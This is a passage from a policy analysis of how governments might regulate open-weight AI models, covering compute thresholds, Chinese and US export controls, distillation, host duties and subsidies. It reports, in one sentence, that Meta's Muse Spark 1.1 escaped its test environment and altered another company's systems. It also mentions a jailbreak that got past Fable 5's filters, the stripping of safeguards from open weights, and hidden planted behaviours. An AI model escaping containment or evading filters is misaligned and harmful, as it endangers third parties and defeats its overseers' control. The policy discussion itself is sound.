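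Europe's exemption is sensible in principle because it reduces paperwork for makers of ordinary open models and treats the most capable models alike, whether or not their weights are public. How well it works depends on whether the amount of computation used in training identifies the dangerous models.

### Models that the thresholds miss

A common estimate of the computation used to train a language model is

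operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens of training text

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time. Moonshot AI has not disclosed what data it trained the model on, but training on 30 trillion tokens would have taken about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nearly twice the EU's threshold but less than a fifth of the American threshold of 10²⁶, which K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach. Z.ai's GLM-5 has about a quarter as many parameters as K3 and probably needed less computation.

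| Rule | Main threshold | Would K3 exceed it on this estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations | Yes |
| Anthropic's June proposal | 10²⁵ operations | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | No |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ operations | No |

The estimate leaves out the later phases of training, which the American rules count and which developers have greatly expanded, so the true total could be much higher. Still, the American threshold may well miss some of the most capable open-weight models. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and distillation lets them transfer skills from a much larger model to a small one without repeating the larger model's training. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, so they could not respond to either trend.

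A developer's finances are also a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. Under the FRONTIER Act, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need independent verification. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, yet its GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software.

A rule limited to the "most advanced" models, such as the Senate draft or the White House framework, could also exempt every open-weight model, however dangerous, if open-weight models always trail closed ones by a few months. Claude Mythos 5 was among the most advanced models when it appeared in June 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it on AISI's networks in November, but closed models had improved by then, so K3.1 Pro might not have counted as most advanced.

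A fixed level of measured ability would avoid this. Officials could, for example, require review of any model that can attack a defended company network without help, and raise the level once defences had improved. They could keep a computation threshold as a quick first filter to decide which models need testing, if it was low enough.

### China's treatment of open releases

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so its government has more power over their release than any other, but it has chosen not to use it. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could certainly have blocked DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and so must have considered the risk acceptable.

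China's main regulation on generative AI dates from July 2023 and covers services offered to the public in China. Companies that host a model there face strict rules on censorship and monitoring. But publishing weights for the rest of the world benefits China because it spreads Chinese technology, attracts investors and talented staff, and lets foreign hosts serve customers whom Chinese companies lack the chips to serve.

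Official statements do not rule out a change in China's policy on open source. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which some observers took as a final decision in its favour. Webster notes that Xi also called for "security and controllability" and for better measures against loss of control. The 2023 regulation also commits the state to weighing development and security equally.

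Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would cause a crackdown, because the best models need expensive hardware, developers build some political restraint into the weights, and the state can trace people who try to reach a large audience online. Attacks on Chinese computers seem a more likely cause. When Webster wrote in August, government tests had placed Chinese models well behind American ones at hacking, which may have reassured officials. K3.1 Pro's results in November give them less reason for reassurance. Chinese banks are as exposed as American ones to attacks that use a published model, so Beijing has its own reasons to want dangerous models tested before release.

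### The argument over exempting open models

One argument for exempting open models from government review is that small developers and researchers often lack lawyers and testing teams, and a slow review could leave the market to a few large companies. Open-weight models also usually trail the best closed ones, so officials with limited time might reasonably test the closed ones first.

These are good reasons to exempt small or weak models, but they don't justify exempting a model because its weights are public. Meta, Amazon and Nvidia all publish weights and can easily afford a review. A threshold based on ability would spare small developers while still requiring review of very capable models. A 30-day review would also be a small burden on researchers, who would get the same weights a month later.

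Reviewers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and give officials and defenders early warning of any danger. This is a good answer to opponents of review who argue that testing the safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy instead replies that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, by distillation or fine-tuning. That reply is weaker because distillation is expensive and copies only part of a model's ability, and a company can watch what customers do when they fine-tune a model on its machines.

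MacCarthy's example of Meta is more persuasive. Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got out of its test environment and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, weeks after it had begun selling access to the model, and planned to publish the weights of the next version. It would make no sense to test Muse Spark 1.1 but exempt the next version because its weights would be public, since nobody could reverse that release.

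A binding review also needs a way to deal with models that fail. MacCarthy would ban them, and compares the ban to gun control, which reduces harm even though some criminals still get guns. Hugging Face and the big cloud companies would have to stop offering a banned model, so most people would find it harder to obtain. The comparison is only partly right, because a model, unlike a gun, is easy to copy, and an organised gang needs to find it only once. A ban would work best against casual users. That could still be a substantial benefit, because in Commey's calculations casual misuse mattered most to whether keeping a model closed was worthwhile.

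If only American companies had to wait for review, Chinese models would reach users sooner, and the review would burden American developers without much gain in safety. MacCarthy would make compliance a condition of selling any model in the United States and seek an agreement with China. That condition would give Chinese companies with American customers a reason to submit their models, but it would not affect a developer willing to publish the weights and forgo those customers.

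### Whether officials judge better than developers

Officials are not clearly better than developers at measuring what a model can do. CAISI's test results for GLM-5.3 largely matched Z.ai's own, which Z.ai had a month earlier. Developers can also pay experts far more than a government can.

Officials have advantages over developers in judging the harm a release would cause. Intelligence agencies know more about foreign hackers, and health agencies know how fast a country could respond to an epidemic. Officials can compare models from several companies, and they don't lose sales by delaying a release. A government with authority over every developer in its territory can also prevent the most optimistic one from deciding for the rest.

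A government check, like a vote among developers, adds little protection if the parties make the same mistakes. Suppose a developer and a government tester each miss one dangerous model in ten, and a release needs approval from both. One dangerous model in a hundred gets through if their mistakes are unrelated, and one in ten if their mistakes are identical. CAISI and Z.ai both relied on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, so their agreement is little evidence about dangers those tests don't measure. The extra check also blocks more safe models. If each party wrongly rejects one safe model in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, 19% fail to get approval.

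Politics can distort officials' judgement, as profit distorts a company's. MacCarthy attributes the August exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new association of small technology companies. Within nine days, the White House was reportedly preparing to change the policy, though no test in that time had shown open-weight models to be more dangerous. An administration that wants to beat China may approve American models too easily, and one that fears blame for a disaster may block useful ones. A minister could also block a company's models to punish it for criticising the government.

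Congress could reduce these risks by separating the testing of a model from the decision to block it. Technical staff at an institute such as CAISI would test the model and publish their main findings, and a politically accountable official would decide whether to block it and give reasons that a court could review. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this by requiring the secretary to publish each final order and the reasons for it, except for sensitive details, and to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. But until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds, so a bad decision could delay a release by up to 45 days. That delay is acceptable for a release that nobody can undo, provided officials use the power rarely.

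The government would also need enough testers. ARI argues that officials will have to do much of the early testing themselves, because there is not yet a market of independent private firms to do it. The executive order provided no new money, according to the Congressional Research Service. In the summer of 2026, leading open-weight models appeared about every six weeks, and closed models were arriving as well. At that pace, an understaffed institute would either delay safe models or approve dangerous ones without looking closely.

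## Controls on chips, copying and use

Governments can also let developers decide whether to publish a model, and instead regulate the chips and data used to build it or the people and companies that use it. Most of these measures don't depend on how dangerous a particular model is, and they differ greatly in whom they affect.

### The June 2026 export order

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department told the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client note from the law firm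 Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The order came after Amazon reported a method that got past Fable 5's filters and led the model to demonstrate an attack on a software flaw. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Attackers could therefore still get help with that task from other models. The order would have protected people only if the filters had also failed against requests that needed Fable 5's full ability.

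On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Four days later it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and prompt warnings of serious jailbreaks. The order's main lasting result was therefore closer testing of one company's models.

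The legal basis was uncertain. A blog essay in the Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence users from a few countries, such as Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from every country. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

An order like this works on a hosted model, which the developer can switch off, but not on downloaded copies. American export rules also exempt software that is already widely available. According to the essay, Anthropic could plausibly have claimed this exemption even for its hosted models, and it would fit published weights much better. A January 2025 rule required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but did not cover open-weight models, as the law firm Perkins Coie explained. The Trump administration later withdrew that rule.

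Export controls could still stop an American developer from publishing weights it has not yet released, because a public download page can't keep foreigners out. According to an article in Just Security, developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access while doing little about misuse within the United States. American controls also wouldn't prevent a Chinese developer from publishing its weights.

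Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls the release a response to American policy. Z.ai can't have built the model in a day, though it may have chosen the release date or the marketing with the order in mind. Either way, foreign customers could see that Washington could cut off their access to Fable 5 but not to a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2.

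### Limiting who can train a model

Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, and the United States and its allies control most of the technology for making them. Dario Amodei argues that without American chips, China can't build models more powerful than those of the United States, and that a shortage of chips would also make it harder to train dangerous models where American law doesn't apply.

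A rough calculation suggests that a limit on chips would have to be very tight to prevent a large training run. The earlier estimate for Kimi K3's main training run was 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. If an Nvidia H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, 10,000 of them would finish the run in about 55 days, 1,000 in a year and a half, and 100 in 15 years. At $2 an hour for each chip, the run would cost about $26 million. Nvidia has sold millions of chips, so smuggling or renting a very small fraction of them could be enough for one run. But a developer also needs chips for experiments, later training and serving customers, so a shortage is more likely to slow a well-funded developer than to stop it.

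Graylin and Rosenwasser think the controls have failed. They write that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions, and that the restrictions pushed China to build a cheaper technology of its own and give it away. AISI's estimates for hacking also show a shorter lag in 2026 than in 2025. But a narrowing gap doesn't show that the controls had no effect, since it might have narrowed faster without them. Moonshot AI had to turn away new subscribers in July because it lacked computing capacity, so the shortage seems real.

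Graylin and Rosenwasser also point out that Beijing discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's H200 after Washington allowed limited sales, although the H200 is better than the Chinese chips available to them. They take this as a sign that China is not racing to build the most powerful AI above all else. It also suggests that Beijing will accept weaker models for a while to build up its own chip industry, which would eventually make American controls less effective.

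Until recently, a Chinese company could legally avoid the controls by renting Nvidia chips in another country. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. *The Business Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot AI expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely, which is the worst case. By early December the rule was too recent to have measurably affected new models.

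If the forecast is right, the rule could delay dangerous open-weight models more than any safeguard built into their weights would. But it can't affect models that are already public, or an attacker who needs only one server to run them. It could also make publication more attractive, because if a company doesn't have enough chips to serve all its customers, foreign hosts can serve the rest.

### Copying by distillation

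Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, lets a developer get more from the chips it has. Those answers show working solutions, so the model doesn't have to discover them by trial and error.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, can partly offset a shortage of chips. At about $20 per million output tokens, 10 billion tokens of answers from Claude Opus 5.5 would cost a company $200,000. Training a model on them once would take about 1/3,000 of the computation needed to train the same model on 30 trillion tokens. These figures leave out failed attempts, and the company would still need a capable model to start with.

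Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones but not level with them. It is uncertain how much further behind they would be without it, because they also make advances of their own. Z.ai, for example, attributed GLM-5.3's hacking ability largely to its own expanded training.

A longer lag would help defenders. Under Commey's formula for delayed releases, a defender who needs five months on average to get ready has a 50% chance of finishing before an attacker who waits five months on average for a substitute. If restrictions on chips and copying raised the attacker's average wait to eight months, the defender's chance would rise to 62%. This assumes that the defender has a capable closed model throughout.

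The dispute is over which kinds of distillation (training on another model's answers) to forbid. The companies that signed the July 2026 letter supporting open weights called distillation a widely used technique and asked policymakers not to confuse it with unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Amodei agrees that the remedy should be targeted, and wants action against "industrial-scale" operations.

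Few people object when Meta trains a small model on the answers of its own larger one, and few would defend a company that opened thousands of accounts under false names to copy a competitor. The cases in between are harder, such as a university that trains a small model on a few thousand answers it paid for, or a start-up that uses a closed model to grade its own model's work. If the law enforced any terms a closed developer wrote, that developer could decide who could compete with it. A rule based on scale and deception would permit most research and still cover the operations that worry Amodei.

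Closed developers would have to do much of the enforcement. They can look for and block suspicious accounts, as Fable 5's filters are meant to do. Limiting a model to vetted partners also delays copying, because outsiders can't collect its answers. None of this prevents a company from distilling an open-weight model on its own machines or using answers it has already collected.

### Banning the use of Chinese models

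In July 2026 some American officials wanted to go further and restrict Chinese open-weight models themselves. MacCarthy, in Tech Policy Press, describes the proposed restrictions as retaliation for the alleged distillation. Lawfare reported that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were "on the table".

Amodei objects to barring American companies from using Chinese models because attackers are rarely legitimate businesses. He is right as far as deliberate misuse goes, since a ransomware gang would ignore a ban that a hospital's lawyers would enforce. A ban would also have prevented Hugging Face, an American company, from using GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in, forcing it to find another open-weight model during the emergency.

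A ban would also be expensive. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, showing that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. At the prices given earlier, a company that ran a million tasks on Claude Opus 5 instead of GLM-5.3 would pay about $1.7 million more. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The group's members have a commercial interest in cheap models, as do their customers.

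A better reason to restrict Chinese models in particular places is that a developer could plant a hidden behaviour that outsiders fail to find, which would matter a great deal in a power station or a military network. A government can address that danger with rules for its own agencies and for critical infrastructure. The rules should cover any model whose origins and training nobody can check, because a hidden flaw in an American or French model would do the same damage.

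*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety testing for Chinese models, as for any other model. Testing at least distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones. A ban based on nationality would cover a small Chinese translation model and exempt an American model that could build cyberattacks.

### Duties on hosts, cloud providers and users

Many people use large open-weight models through a hosting service, which can filter requests and close accounts. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on AI but argues that companies providing access to models are often well placed to act against misuse.

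In the invented example from the discussion of misuse, 320 of the published model's 400 hostile users succeeded and did $640 million of damage. Suppose half of the 400 used hosts, and a new legal duty on hosts made their safeguards as good as a closed model's, so that only 5% of hostile users got past them. If nobody changed their behaviour, 170 would succeed and the damage would fall to $340 million. If half of those using hosts switched to private machines, 245 would succeed and do $490 million of damage, so the duty would still be worth having even though determined attackers could avoid it.

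A law requiring hosts to use filters would work best for the largest models, which few people can run at home. It would not cover hosts in countries without such a law. Small hosts might find good filters too expensive, so a government could limit the requirement to models above a measured level of ability or supply tested filters itself.

A company that rents out whole machines doesn't normally see what customers run on them, and inspecting their work would destroy the privacy that hospitals and banks pay for. But it can check who is renting a large server and keep records for the police. That would deter some criminals and make others easier to trace, but a gang could use stolen identities, and a state could buy its own machines.

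Policymakers in Washington have also debated making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. Liability based on a model's country of origin would have the same faults as a ban on use. If companies were instead liable for ignoring obvious misuse, hosts of any model would have a reason to be careful.

Penalties for harmful use punish the offender, not developers or hosts. They suit crimes in which the victim can often identify the offender, such as making a fake sexual image of a classmate. They do much less against an anonymous attacker who runs a model privately in a country that won't extradite. Punishment after a biological attack also comes too late to prevent the harm, and the threat of it can't deter a model that acts against its holder's wishes.

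### Paying for safer open models

Governments could also pay developers to publish safer models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes an advance market commitment, in which the US government sets standards for performance and safety and promises to pay any American developer whose open-weight model meets them. The government would pay only on delivery and take no share in the company. Hedlin thinks this would need tens of billions of dollars, because investors hesitate to fund companies that give their main product away.

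Hedlin also proposes that government agencies prefer secure American open-weight models when they need to adapt a model or run it themselves. Closed developers could sell distillation rights to American open-weight developers, which would make some of the copying legal and pay the companies being copied. A more modest bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports.

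Public money could improve the models that honest people use. It would not stop an attacker, who can choose the least safe model available. If it produced open-weight models better at hacking than any existing ones, it could make attacks easier. If the government measured safety by counting refusals, it would reward training that somebody can undo for a few hundred dollars. It would be better to pay for a model only if it stays below a set level of danger after expert testers have removed its refusals and trained it further.

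Hedlin's strongest argument is that methods for leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model would spread. The United States, which has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity, could develop better methods and share them with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Chinese developers might adopt a method that was cheap and didn't weaken their models in other ways. Filtering dangerous biology out of training data may come close to this, but no comparable method exists for hacking.

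Hedlin adds that the United States and China could more easily reach an agreement on open-weight models if both published leading ones, because each would then be giving something up. Without strong open-weight models of its own, the United States could seem to be trying only to weaken China's AI industry.

### China's draft export controls

China may restrict its open-weight models before the United States does. On 16 October 2026 its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), the draft targets the strongest models.

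*Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that China's draft rules would control the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or APIs. The American order of June instead cut off hosted access. China's approach suits open weights better because it applies when a technology leaves the country, so it could stop a release before anyone abroad has a copy.

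AsiaOne reports that the current draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. A new model would presumably still need the simplified licence, which officials could refuse.

ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights less than two weeks later, so the draft had not stopped open releases by then. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from CNAS, the Washington think tank that also published Remler's study, nevertheless describes a potential shift in Chinese policy.

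Such a shift would affect many countries. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of which involve large language models. Forty of those 50 disclose how they build their models. Nineteen start from an existing open-weight model, 17 train from scratch and four do both, so 23 of the 40 depend at least partly on somebody else's weights. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Alibaba's Qwen.

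If China stopped publishing weights, these countries would have to switch to weights from Meta, Amazon or Mistral to keep up, or pay for hosted models that a foreign government might cut off, as Washington did in June. Their safest course is to keep copies of several models from different countries and employ staff who can adapt them.

If Beijing blocked open-weight releases, it would also deprive attackers of the strongest open-weight models, and would probably lengthen the lag more than anything Washington could do alone. The Chinese state and the companies it favoured would still have their best models, but poorer countries would lose access to them. Beijing could avoid most of that loss by licensing releases based on tests for dangerous abilities, so that it withheld only the few most dangerous models.
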